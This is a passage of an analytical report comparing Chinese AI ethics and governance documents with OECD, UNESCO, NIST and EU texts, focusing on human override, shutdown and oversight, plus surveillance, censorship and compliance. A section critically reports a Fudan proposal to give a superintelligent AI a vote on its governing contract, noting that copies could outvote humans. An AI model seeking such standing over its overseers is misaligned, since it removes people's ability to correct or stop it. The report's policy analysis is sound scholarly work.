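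Which side is stricter therefore depends on the product and the date. In December 2026, China is stricter about launching a public chatbot and about starting risky research. Neither side yet has a strong AI-specific duty of human oversight in force for the loan model, but the EU will be clearly stricter from December 2027 if it keeps to its timetable. The EU already has tighter limits on real-time police face recognition in public places.

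The hospital's software is the closest case. China's government panel gives it more independent scrutiny before development, while the EU will have more precise requirements for the finished product. A patient would be safest with both, because a committee reviewing a plan cannot know how the software will perform, and a notified body sees the software only after the main design choices have been made.

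## How does it compare with the OECD principles and other international texts?

The best-known international AI principles come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies. China is not a member, but it accepted many of the same commitments through the G20 group of large economies and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Since 2023 it has also made its own proposals. None of these texts is legally binding. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI binds the countries that ratify it, but China has not signed it.

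### The OECD AI Principles

OECD ministers adopted the principles on 22 May 2019, less than four weeks before China's expert committee published the 2019 Principles. They form part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first AI standard that governments agreed on together. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society helped to prepare it, and ministers revised it in May 2024. The current version has five values:

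1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality.
2. Rights and democratic values. Those who build or run AI should obey the law, respect human rights and democracy, treat people fairly and protect their privacy.
3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with AI, and those it harms should get enough information to challenge the result.
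4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions.
5. Accountability. Those who build or run AI should answer for it, keep its data and decisions traceable, and manage risks at every stage.

Under the OECD's five policy recommendations, governments should invest in research, widen access to data and computing power, make flexible rules that work across borders, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally.

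Countries outside the OECD can adhere to the principles too. By May 2024 there were 47 adherents, including Brazil, Singapore and the EU. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment, so the organisation expects adherents to do their best but cannot punish them. The next progress report is due by May 2029, and after that the OECD only has to produce one every ten years.

### Override, repair and retirement

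Two OECD clauses deal directly with human control. Under clause 1.2(b), those who build, deploy or operate AI should have safeguards such as "capacity for human agency and oversight". The safeguards should also address deliberate or accidental misuse and uses the developer did not intend. They should be "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art", which leaves each organisation a lot of discretion.

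Clause 1.4(b) calls for mechanisms to ensure that AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour" can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". For example, if the bank's loan model starts refusing farmers who would repay, a loan officer can override it by approving one of them. Engineers can repair it by adding farm records and retraining it. If that fails, the bank can retire the model but will need officers to take over the applications in progress.

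The closest Chinese clauses are in several different documents:

| OECD wording | Closest Chinese clause | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| "human agency and oversight" | 2021 Norms, Article 3(4): choosing, leaving and halting | The Norms list particular rights; the OECD leaves the method open |
| Safeguards against misuse | 2021 Norms, Article 20: ban on illegal and harmful uses | The Norms address the user's conduct more than the system's safeguards |
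| "overridden" | 2026 Measures, Article 15: users can control, guide and intervene | Reviewers examine this before a project starts |
| "repaired" | 2021 Norms, Article 17: readiness to help others intervene; Framework 2.0: return to an earlier version | The Norms do not mention repair by name |
| "decommissioned safely" | Robot guidelines of November 2026: ending a robot's operation | They cover only robots; the Norms probably cover only a pause |

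The Chinese right to halt AI is broader in one respect, because people can use it "at any time" without needing a reason. The OECD clause depends on harm or undesired behaviour, and the words "as appropriate" weaken it further. But the OECD clause covers more of what an operator may need to do. For example, a bank that pauses a faulty loan model protects applicants for a day or two, but then has to fix or replace the model.

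While drafting the 2026 Measures, China moved away from the OECD's wording on misuse by dropping misuse and abuse from the developer's risk assessment.

The OECD principles also call for people harmed by an AI system to be able to challenge its output. The 2021 Norms have no direct equivalent. Article 24 of China's privacy law comes closer and, unlike the OECD principles, is binding.

### The G20 and UNESCO texts

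China is linked to the OECD principles through its membership of the G20. G20 ministers agreed on the G20 AI Principles on 9 June 2019, and their leaders took them up in Osaka later that month. The G20 supported the OECD's five values but only took note of its five policy recommendations. The OECD is inconsistent about how firmly the leaders committed themselves. Its introduction to the principles describes them as "welcoming" the G20 text, while OECD (2024), a report on how governments have used the principles, describes them as "endorsing" it.

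The G20 took its text from the 2019 version of the OECD principles, which differed from the current version on human control. The 2019 version mentioned a "capacity for human determination" but had no clause on overriding, repairing or retiring a system. The OECD added that clause in 2024, so China never accepted it through the G20. However, China's expert committee had already included a right to halt AI in the 2021 Norms, more than two and a half years before the OECD's change.

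China supported the G20 text, which also includes respect for "democratic values". The 2019 Principles and the 2021 Norms, both drafted by Chinese experts, do not include that phrase.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has much wider support. All 193 member states, including China, adopted it in November 2021, though the United States was not a member at the time. The recommendation treats human oversight mainly as a question of responsibility. Governments should always be able to trace that responsibility to a person or an organisation. People may choose to hand over control to AI in limited contexts, but they remain responsible for the result. As a rule, they should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI.

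Under this approach, the hospital could let its software adjust the dose of a blood-pressure drug, but a doctor would have to decide whether to withdraw treatment. The 2021 Norms also give humans final responsibility, but have no special rule for life-and-death decisions.

The UNESCO text also rejects using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and the 2021 Norms have no comparable ban. But UNESCO has no inspectors or court to decide whether a police camera network amounts to mass surveillance. Member states report on their own progress every four years and can choose which programmes to include.

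### The US framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary, like TC260's frameworks, and divides risk management into four continuing tasks: assigning responsibility (govern), working out what a system is for and whom it may affect (map), testing it (measure), and acting on the results (manage).

NIST is more precise about reliability than China's expert committee was, because it adopts the usual engineering definition. It also makes "valid and reliable" the basis for the other qualities of trustworthy AI, such as safety, explainability and fairness. A loan model that gives the same wrong score every time is consistent but not valid, so it would not meet that basic requirement.

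Under the NIST framework, organisations should have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that does not perform as intended, and staff should know who is responsible for doing so. This is close to the OECD's later override clause and usefully adds a responsible person. But NIST sets no limits on error rates and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. TC260's frameworks cover loss of control more fully, which the NIST framework does not treat as a separate risk.

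### What China proposes abroad

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The English text from China's Ministry of Commerce describes AI governance as "a common task faced by all countries in the world". The initiative contains China's clearest international statement on human control. Under the initiative, developers should make AI more explainable and predictable, always keep it under human control, and build trustworthy technology that people can review, monitor and trace. These demands closely follow Articles 3(4) and 12 of the 2021 Norms.

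The initiative also covers relations between states. In the Chinese text, suppliers of AI to other countries should respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread false information or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt AI supply chains, an apparent reference to US limits on exports of advanced chips. China submitted the initiative again to a UN panel on science and technology in November 2025 (UNCTAD, *Contribution by China*, 2025), so it was still China's position two years later.

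The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed on 26 July 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026) presents the 2023 initiative as the foundation and the plan as a move towards practical cooperation. The full text, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 13 points. Most are about building and spreading AI, including data centres, clean power, open-source software, shared data and the use of AI in public services.

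Only the tenth point is mainly about safety. It calls for risk assessment, different controls for different levels of risk, a testing system, emergency response and more interpretable AI. The plan's stated aims include "controllability", but it has no clause on human oversight and nothing on overriding or stopping a system. In that respect it is weaker than the 2023 initiative and the OECD principles. China was still interested in human control, since TC260 made preventing loss of control a general principle of Framework 2.0 seven weeks later, but the plan's purpose was to attract partners for AI development.

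The third proposal, the International AI Ethics Governance Action Plan, came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. MIIT and other government bodies guided its preparation. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) lists its main themes:

- ethical governance throughout the life of an AI system
- controls that vary with the type and level of risk
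- rules that can adapt quickly
- cooperation between companies along the supply chain
- public support for ethical AI.

MLex's *China unveils global AI-ethics plan with tiered-risk framework* (2026) reports that the plan includes separate oversight arrangements for AI agents and embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other physical machines. "Oversight" here probably means supervision by governments, not a person's ability to stop a machine. On trustworthiness, Xinhua reports that MIIT will encourage companies to develop and share technology for explaining AI decisions, protecting privacy and reducing bias. It will also encourage them to settle who is responsible for what. For example, if a hospital in Kenya adapted a Chinese model, the hospital and the developer would need to agree on who monitors its errors.

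Neither account mentions a duty to let people override or stop AI. If the plan has no such duty, China is proposing less human control abroad than it expects of its own developers under the 2026 Measures.

The National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued a separate plan on AI cooperation the same day. It covers eight areas, including data, computing power, training, standards and ethics, according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026). Its stated aims include closing the "global intelligence divide", as Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports.

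### Sovereignty, development and access

The Chinese proposals give states a larger role than the OECD principles do, and give poorer countries more attention:

| | OECD principles | 2023 initiative | 2025 action plan | 2026 ethics plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Oversight; safe override, repair and retirement | AI always under human control | Controllability as a general aim | Separate oversight for agents and embodied AI |
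| Sovereignty | No mention | Suppliers respect other countries' sovereignty and laws | A guiding principle | Countries act according to national conditions |
| Poorer countries | One direct mention, in the clause on cooperation | A stronger voice in global governance | Infrastructure, training and joint laboratories | Help with governance skills |
| Main forum | OECD and other forums | UN | UN | Within the framework of UN agreements |

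The 2025 action plan does not use the term "human rights" and refers to rights only in connection with intellectual property and with women and children. The OECD text includes human rights in its second values-based principle, but it covers development only briefly. It mentions reducing inequality, but its specific proposals do not include computing power for countries that have little of it.

UNESCO shares China's concern about this gap. Its recommendation repeatedly addresses the needs of low- and middle-income countries, and includes human rights and human dignity among its core values. A government can therefore support wider access to AI without leaving human rights out of its guidance.

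Developing countries do need access to AI. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report, warns that without effective cooperation they may remain "data providers, market consumers, and rule adopters". Access can also improve safety, because a country without its own data centres or AI specialists would find it hard to test a foreign model. Yao calls for cooperation that builds local skills instead of new forms of dependence. One example in the report is a Malaysian company that runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. This gives Malaysia more choice, but it also has to rely on Chinese suppliers for the hardware.

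Access to AI can also conflict with control over it. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents the free release of the model Kimi K3 as a sign of China's growing strength in AI. Open models help universities that cannot afford a commercial service, but developers cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. As China's open models spread, it becomes harder to keep them under the kind of control its 2023 initiative calls for.

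Another difference is the choice of forum. China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, and the 2025 action plan supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel now has 40 experts, and the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to Yao. Every country has a seat at the UN, whereas the OECD's members wrote its principles without China. By contrast, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

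### Real convergence or cheap agreement?

On paper, the texts have become quite similar. Each of the five OECD values has at least a partial counterpart in the 2019 Principles or the 2021 Norms. Human control and trustworthiness have also become more prominent. In 2019, the researchers Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found transparency in 73, but freedom or autonomy in only 34 and trust in 28. Many of those guidelines came from companies and campaign groups, so they are not directly comparable with government texts. Still, it would be unusual for a government to publish AI principles today without mentioning human oversight.

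China and the United States have also supported each other's texts. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote. The first, in March, was a US resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. The second, in July, was a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored.

A sceptic would reply that governments agree so easily because the texts require almost nothing of them. A signature is evidence that a government is serious only if serious governments are more likely to sign than others. Suppose half of all governments are serious about human control. If every government signs a vague declaration, the chance that a signatory is serious remains 50%. If the text allowed foreign inspections, perhaps 90% of serious governments and 30% of the others would sign. The chance that a signatory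 was serious would then be 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%.

The two UN resolutions fit this argument, since both cover only non-military AI and so avoid the uses that states least want restricted. Agreement also tends to stop where a text would require a government to give something up. The United States would be unlikely to accept China's language on coercive trade measures. The OECD principles call for reliable information "while ensuring respect for freedom of expression", which would be hard to reconcile with China's controls on political content. There is also disagreement over whether the two sides mean the same thing by the words they share.

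General texts can still have consequences, because they can shape binding ones later. For example, EU lawmakers based the AI Act's definition of an AI system largely on the OECD's. In China, ideas from the 2019 Principles reappeared as review criteria in the 2026 Measures. That is evidence that vague principles can matter, but not that international agreement changed Chinese policy. The 2021 Norms cite China's own plan and principles as their basis, and Chinese officials might have written much the same rules if the G20 had never discussed AI.

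Common wording also lets a company that sells in several countries organise its safety work under the same headings everywhere, even if the detailed rules differ. It would save much more work if one country accepted another's test results. The 2025 action plan proposes platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments, which would be a far better test of convergence than another declaration. Regulators would have to agree on what to measure, which failures matter and how many are too many. CAICT found in January 2026 that even results from different Chinese institutions were hard to compare. Another drawback is that each government would have to let a foreign laboratory's judgment count in its own market.

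## Do the same words hide different values?

*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares China's 2019 Principles with the EU expert group's guidelines of the same year. Both call for AI that is fair, protects privacy and stays under human control, but the paper concludes that these similar principles come from different traditions and serve different goals.

In their account, the Chinese principles draw on Confucian ideas. A government earns authority through competence and virtue, and individuals owe the community self-discipline and a sense of responsibility. The European guidelines come from the Enlightenment and the memory of totalitarian rule, so their main purpose is to protect each person from harm, including harm by the state. Fung and Etienne give three main examples:

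- Strictness. The European experts wrote that AI "must be fair", while the Chinese committee wanted developers to eliminate discrimination "as much as possible". The first is a rule and the second is an ideal to work towards.
- Fairness. The Europeans named groups of people, for example by gender, ethnicity and disability. The Chinese committee wrote about upgrading all industries, narrowing regional gaps and preventing data monopolies.
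- Privacy. In Europe, privacy means protection from both companies and the state. In China it means protection from companies, while the state "retains full access".

The difference over privacy matters most. If it is real, a loan applicant in China or Europe is protected from a bank that sells her records, but only the applicant in Europe is protected from police who want to read them.

Fung and Etienne also note that about 70% of Chinese respondents in a 2018 survey said they trusted AI, while Western audiences had grown up with films about murderous machines. The European principles therefore had to create public trust, which the Chinese principles could assume already existed.

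Fung and Etienne call the Chinese and European principles complementary and want governments to adopt them together. Chinese and European engineers learn the same methods and publish at the same conferences, and both sides help write international technical standards.

### Is culture the explanation?

Other researchers emphasise the overlap. In 2020, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues compared 36 prominent sets of AI principles and found eight common themes, which they thought might be the "normative core" of the field. Fung and Etienne reply that people can agree on a principle without agreeing on what it entails. Both claims can be true, because counting shared themes does not show what a government will do when two of them conflict.

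In another 2020 paper, *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues in Britain and China argued that misunderstandings damage trust between cultures more than people often suppose. They added that people can agree on practical matters for different reasons. For example, two doctors may both want an override button on the hospital's dosing software, one because patients have rights and the other because doctors have duties.

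Some misunderstandings begin with translation. Kaushik (2021), in *AI Ethics*, criticises the 2021 Norms as badly drafted and hard to comprehend, citing a demand that officials "rush for quick success". The Chinese text of Article 5 asks for the opposite. Similarly, the official English version of the *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, 2019) adds "as much as possible" to a Chinese sentence that simply calls for eliminating bias and discrimination.

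Chinese philosophers also disagree about what their tradition implies. Fung and Etienne describe harmony as a balance that people reach by controlling extreme passions and avoiding conflict. Chenyang Li, in *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* (2014), argues that harmony needs difference and even tension, and is not the same as conformity. He can cite the *Analects* of Confucius, in which a good person seeks harmony but not sameness. On Li's reading, a harmonious AI policy would leave room for people who object to it.

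Duty does not have to exclude rights either. The Hong Kong philosopher Joseph Chan treats rights as a fallback for when people fail in their duties to each other. A good official would respect a citizen's privacy without being told to, but the citizen still needs a right to it in case the official is not good. A Confucian could therefore support strong legal limits on the state.

Japan, which Fung and Etienne mention themselves, also complicates the cultural explanation. It has a similar Confucian and Buddhist heritage, but its people trust their government less than people in many EU countries trust theirs. Political institutions and recent history may explain as much as Confucianism does.

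The evidence that Chinese citizens accept state access to their data is also weak because people may not tell a stranger what they think of the government. In a 2024 study by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, more than 90% of Chinese respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly. The researchers also used a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If one group sees three harmless statements and agrees with 1.8 on average, and another sees the same three plus a sensitive one and agrees with 2.4, about 60% must agree with the sensitive one. With this method, support for the Party fell to between 50% and 70%. The study was not about AI, but it gives good reason to doubt answers to direct questions about trust in state surveillance.

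### Testing the claim on the texts

Fung and Etienne analysed only the 2019 Principles, and later texts have weakened parts of their case.

The European and Chinese texts differ less in strictness than the quotations suggest. Under the European guidelines, which were not binding, developers should remove discriminatory bias from data "where possible". Still, the Chinese texts often state an aim instead of a requirement. Under Article 13 of the Norms, for example, developers should "strive" for fair and non-discriminatory systems.

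The contrast over vulnerable groups has faded. TC260's Ethics-Safety Guidelines of May 2026 cover minors, older people and people with disabilities, according to SESEC. Xinhua reports that MIIT plans to protect the rights of women, children, older people and people with disabilities as part of carrying out the July 2026 international action plan. Neither list includes ethnic minorities, but China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity and belief.

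China's AI ethics documents have used different Chinese terms for rights. The Chinese text of the 2019 Principles requires AI development to ensure the safety of society and respect 人类权益, "the rights and interests of humanity". The Chinese text of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative uses the same phrase. This phrase is broader and vaguer than 人权, the usual term for human rights, because "interests" can include higher incomes or better public services. The 2021 Norms do use 人权. Article 3(1) calls for respect for human rights, but also for observing national or regional ethics and putting the public interest first (坚持公共利益优先).

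European law also lets governments restrict many rights for the public good. During an epidemic, for instance, a hospital in China or the EU might use patient records without asking each patient. But under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a restriction must have a basis in law, be necessary and proportionate, and leave the essence of the right intact. The Norms give the public interest priority without any such test, and this difference in wording supports Fung and Etienne.

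In the claim about privacy, "full access" is too strong as a description of the law, though it may be closer to what the police can do in practice. Under Article 7 of the Norms, officials should respect privacy and freedom when they use their power over AI. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, also covers state bodies, which may handle personal data only within their legal powers and as far as their duties require. They don't have to tell people about it if that would obstruct their work.

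### Do the 2026 guidelines put the nation first?

SESEC writes that TC260's May 2026 guidelines put national interest and social order first, ahead of individual well-being. If that were accurate, it would be strong evidence for reading Chinese AI ethics as collectivist.

TC260's official explanation, which SESEC translated, does not contain this ranking. National interest is not among its nine principles. The first is a people-centred commitment to human well-being, and the second is "Life Above All Else", which is hard to reconcile with putting the nation first.

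The explanation's list of risks fits SESEC's reading a little better. It puts a challenge to human dominance over AI first, disruption of public order second, and harm to life, health and fundamental rights fifth of six. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026) reports that the April draft also listed the weakening of human control first. But the order of a list is weak evidence of priorities, and the two lists here support different readings.

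SESEC does not quote a clause to support its claim. *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) does quote the guidelines, under which AI applications should always serve "the common well-being of humanity". The ranking is best treated as SESEC's interpretation. It may fairly describe how Chinese regulators think, but it should not be cited as a rule that TC260 wrote.

"People-centred" is ambiguous. The Chinese phrase, 以人为本, literally means taking people as the root. The *Guanzi*, an ancient book on government, presents looking after people as a way for a ruler to strengthen the state, which is secure when its root is in good order. Modern officials may mean the phrase more generously, but it doesn't settle whether each person counts separately or the population counts as a whole.

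### Who is the "human" in human control?

Jiang and Shi quote the May guidelines as saying that "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans". This rules out control by a machine but does not settle which humans are in charge, and there are at least four candidates.

Under Article 3(4) of the Norms, the user can refuse or leave a service, but the company has much more power because it chooses the model's goals and writes its instructions.

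The state can overrule the company. It can demand a security assessment before a chatbot is released to the public, and order a provider to change or suspend a service. The Communist Party in turn directs the state. The 2021 Norms do not mention the Party, but the March 2022 policy on science ethics calls for its central leadership over scientific work. The Cybersecurity Law, which now commits the state to improving AI ethics, has since January 2026 also required cybersecurity work to uphold the Party's leadership (Article 3).

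The patient, the hospital, the health ministry and the Party often want the same thing, such as dosing software that a nurse can override. But if a student asks a Chinese chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the company has to make it refuse or avoid the question, even though the student wants an answer and the model may be able to give one. The chatbot is under human control, but the student is not the one controlling it.

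"Trustworthy" is ambiguous in the same way. A regulator can trust this chatbot to stay within political limits, while the student has good reason not to trust it on modern history.

Some Western commentators noticed the role of the state as soon as the Norms appeared. Shen, in *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time*, linked their emphasis on user rights to Beijing's campaign to reduce the influence of large technology companies. Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS told Shen that China had chosen a "heavy-handed model" in which the state manages the long-term social effects of AI, but she also called its thinking "remarkably forward-looking". On this reading, the Norms give users rights mainly against companies, and the state protects users. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* likewise classes the Norms as applying mainly to the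 private sector, even though some of them are for officials.

### Political content and surveillance

Critics argue that China's ethical language is hard to take seriously alongside its censorship. Under Article 4 of the 2023 rules on generative AI, providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. A user's right to leave a chatbot has limited value if every other legal chatbot has the same restrictions.

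The technical tests reflect the same priorities. In February 2024, TC260 published safety requirements for generative AI that included test questions and pass marks. A model had to refuse at least 95% of one set of questions, many of them political, and no more than 5% of a second set, which included questions about China's political system, history and culture. A company therefore could not pass by blocking every sensitive subject. No text sets comparable pass marks for letting a person override a model. TC260 can write exact tests when the state wants them, though refusals are also easier to count than meaningful human control.

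The more serious criticism is about surveillance. Kaushik found it surprising that a country should publish an ethics code while using face recognition to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the north-western region of Xinjiang, and emotion detection against them. Kaushik's commentary mentions these practices without documenting them, but others have investigated:

- The New York Times reported in April 2019 that police in the city of Sanmenxia, far from Xinjiang, had used software to check whether residents were Uyghurs 500,000 times in one month.
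- In December 2020 the surveillance research group IPVM published a 2018 Huawei test report on face recognition software with a "Uyghur alarm". Huawei said that this was only a test.
- The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. It described extensive surveillance as part of that treatment.

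China rejects the UN assessment and describes its measures in Xinjiang as lawful action against terrorism and extremism.

The first two cases predate the 2021 Norms, so they are not evidence that anyone violated them. A developer who built a "Uyghur alarm" today would clearly violate Article 13, on discrimination, and officials who ordered it would struggle to reconcile the order with Article 7. The problem is that a Uyghur resident could not enforce either article, and officials could answer that public security is in the public interest, which the Norms put first.

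Defenders of the Chinese approach can reply that users have gained rights, some of them binding. Since March 2022, platforms have had to let people switch off personalised recommendations or choose ones that ignore their personal characteristics. Since June 2025, an organisation that uses face recognition to verify identity has had to offer a reasonable alternative to anyone who refuses it. Courts had begun to protect people from unwanted face recognition earlier. Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had replaced its fingerprint entry system with face scans. In 2021 an appeal court ordered the park to delete his facial and fingerprint data.

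Guo's case shows that these rights can be enforced against a company. It doesn't show whether someone could win the same order against a police force, which would be a harder test.

Defenders can also point to Western double standards, since the EU AI Act exempts national security uses. Fung and Etienne cite a Carnegie Endowment study in which 51% of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. This usefully corrects the idea that only authoritarian states buy such technology. But the study doesn't measure repression, because it counts a country with cameras at one airport the same as a country that tracks an ethnic group.

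The AI Act's exemption leaves other limits in place. In October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments may not make telecoms companies store everyone's traffic data simply to fight crime. They may do so for a limited time when they face a serious threat to national security, but a court or independent body must be able to review the order. European governments have often resisted such rulings, and their security services also work in secret, but European citizens can challenge the state before judges who do not answer to the ruling party. In China, the constitution makes the courts answerable to the legislature, and the Communist Party leads both.

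### A Chinese view from Fudan University

A report from Fudan University in Shanghai is a useful check on claims about what "the Chinese" think. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher of technology, and colleagues (2026) wrote *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, on risk and ethics in an age of superintelligence, for a forum at the World AI Conference in July. The report's advisers include Fan Kefeng, vice-president of a state standards institute that helped draft the May guidelines, so it has a connection to the people who write policy, but it is academic work and not a government position.

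Yang and colleagues argue that ethical principles have always been weak because nobody has to obey them. Governments and companies have responded by turning principles into laws, institutions and computer code. Yang and colleagues think this works for ordinary AI but not for superintelligence, which would be a new kind of agent rather than a tool.

Yang and colleagues also think the usual method of identifying a risk, estimating its probability and managing it misses harm that develops within a relationship. Their main example is Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and later killed himself. His father sued Google. They see the case as more than a technical fault or one man's psychological problem, because they argue that the chatbot had taken the place of a close companion but could not bear a companion's responsibilities.

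Their solution is a "contract" between people and machines that both can renegotiate. They describe the engineering in some detail:

1. An AI system compares its own predictions with those of a reference model, and adds up the differences as it works.
2. If the total passes a set limit, the system treats this as a sign of moral conflict and stops acting on its own.
3. A second program isolates instructions that contradict each other, such as saving a life inside a house and never entering a private home.
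4. The system explains the conflict in ordinary language to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public, which makes the final decision.
5. Engineers add the decision to the system's rules.

The first step is the weakest because a model's surprise can come from an unusual dialect that raises no moral question, while an injustice it has seen many times may cause none. If the bank's records are full of unfair refusals of farmers, another unfair refusal will look normal and the system won't flag it. Even if the system just met its minimum targets, catching 90% of conflicts and explaining 95% of those clearly enough for the committee, 14.5% of conflicts would never reach the committee in a usable form (1 − 0.9 × 0.95).

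The report does not fit neatly on either side of the debate on culture. Most of its philosophy is European. It draws on Hobbes on the social contract and the contemporary German thinker Peter Sloterdijk on shared spaces, and its demand to treat humans as the "end" of AI (以人为目的) sounds like Kant. Chinese classics appear mainly in a short passage on dealing with risks early, which retells a story from the *Han Feizi*. In the story, a physician warns a ruler about an illness while it is still easy to treat, and the ruler ignores him until it is too late. Han Fei was a Legalist, who preferred strict laws to Confucian virtue.

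On power, though, the report comes closer to what Fung and Etienne would predict. Hobbes used the sea monster Leviathan as an image of the sovereign state, but Yang and colleagues use it for multinational technology companies. They want citizens to be able to demand explanations and protest against decisions by these companies' systems, but pay much less attention to police use of AI. A companion booklet, *放心与放大* (2026) by Yang and Li, adds that people must be able to understand an AI decision, intervene in it and trace who is responsible. It also warns of concentrated power, mostly that of algorithms and capital. The booklet takes its central slogan, about reassuring people and enlarging their abilities, from the Tencent Research Institute, part of one of China's largest technology companies.

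The report also links ethics to national strength. It states that the final goal of AI ethics is to help make China a leading power in science and technology, and it sorts ethical issues by their effect on innovation and on "basic order" (基础秩序). It treats privacy as a problem engineers can handle, but classes fairness and the digital divide among the issues that are bad for innovation and should be approached with caution. A European ethics report might well raise the cost of regulation too, but it would be unusual for it to treat fairness mainly as an obstacle.

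Yang and colleagues contradict themselves on human control. Their committee gives humans the final decision, but in a later chapter a superintelligent system has one vote on changes to the contract, equal to the vote of any human. They argue that the system would have no reason to obey a contract that was really a command, since people would be too weak to enforce it. But software can be copied, so in a community of 1,000 people, a system that made 1,001 copies of itself would have a majority if each copy could vote. Giving the system a vote is hard to reconcile with the official demand that AI always remain under human control, and shows that Chinese experts do not all hold the official view.

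### Differences in wording and differences in practice

| Subject | Difference in the wording | Difference in how institutions act |
|---|---|---|
| Removing bias | Small; both sides make allowance for what is possible | Large for ethnic profiling by police |
| Privacy from the state | Moderate; Chinese law limits officials but with broad exceptions | Large; European courts can rule against security policies |
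| Rights and the public interest | Clear; the Norms put the public interest first, without a test of proportionality | Large; in China the Party-led state decides what the public interest is |
| Democracy and freedom | Hidden; both sides use the words | Large; only European voters can remove the ruling party |
| Human control | Small; neither side's principles settle every conflict between user, company and state | Moderate for everyday products, large for political content |

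"Democracy" is the clearest case of one word with two meanings. China's 2023 initiative includes democracy and freedom among the common values of humanity, and Chinese officials describe their one-party system as a "whole-process people's democracy". A diplomat from an EU country could endorse the same sentence but take "democracy" to mean competitive elections.

Fung and Etienne are therefore right that shared words can hide different values, but they overstate how much of the difference comes from Confucian and Enlightenment traditions. Much of the difference depends on who can say no to the state. This affects which international agreements are worth having. China and the EU could agree on how quickly a nurse must be able to override dosing software, because both can test it and neither has to give up power. An agreement on privacy would need to specify whether it covers the police.

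## Is the guidance followed?

Public evidence on whether China's AI ethics guidance is followed can show that an organisation has a document, that it has a working procedure, or that people's behaviour has changed. In a hospital that uses dosing software, the document might be a written rule that nurses can override a dose. The procedure would include an override button, trained staff and a log of every override. A change in behaviour would mean that nurses actually step in when a dose is wrong. Most of the evidence is about documents, some is about procedures, and very little is about behaviour.

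### Ethics committees and the pilot

The government can count ethics committees and projects that need expert re-examination, because organisations enter both on the national platform described in 中国科学技术信息研究所's *国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台建设项目用户操作手册* (2023). However, no total for AI seems to be public. A total for all sciences would help little, since it would include committees that only review animal experiments or drug trials.

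Zhao (赵), a law professor at Beihang University, argues in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* (2025) that science ethics review in China is often only a formality. He attributes this to unclear rules about what committees should review, by what standards and how. His article is a legal analysis, not a survey, so it cannot show how many committees have this problem. It also predates the 2026 Measures.

Liu Junrong, the medical ethicist who finds committees uneven, also says in 张's *AI与伦理* that after approval, researchers must follow the plan and consent forms, not just appear to.

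The 2026 pilot should produce better evidence, but its results do not seem to be public yet. On 26 August, halfway through the pilot, MIIT vice-minister Xin Guobin said the ministry was organising ethics reviews in several cities. 成都商报's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026) reports his figures for computing power and technical standards, but none for projects reviewed, changed or refused. The cities report only after the pilot ends on 30 November, so the lack of results is not yet evidence either way.

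Even when figures appear, a lack of refusals will be hard to interpret. If committees refuse 2% of projects, a city that reviews 50 has about a 36% chance of having no refusals (0.98⁵⁰). Data on which changes committees asked for and whether developers made them would be more informative.

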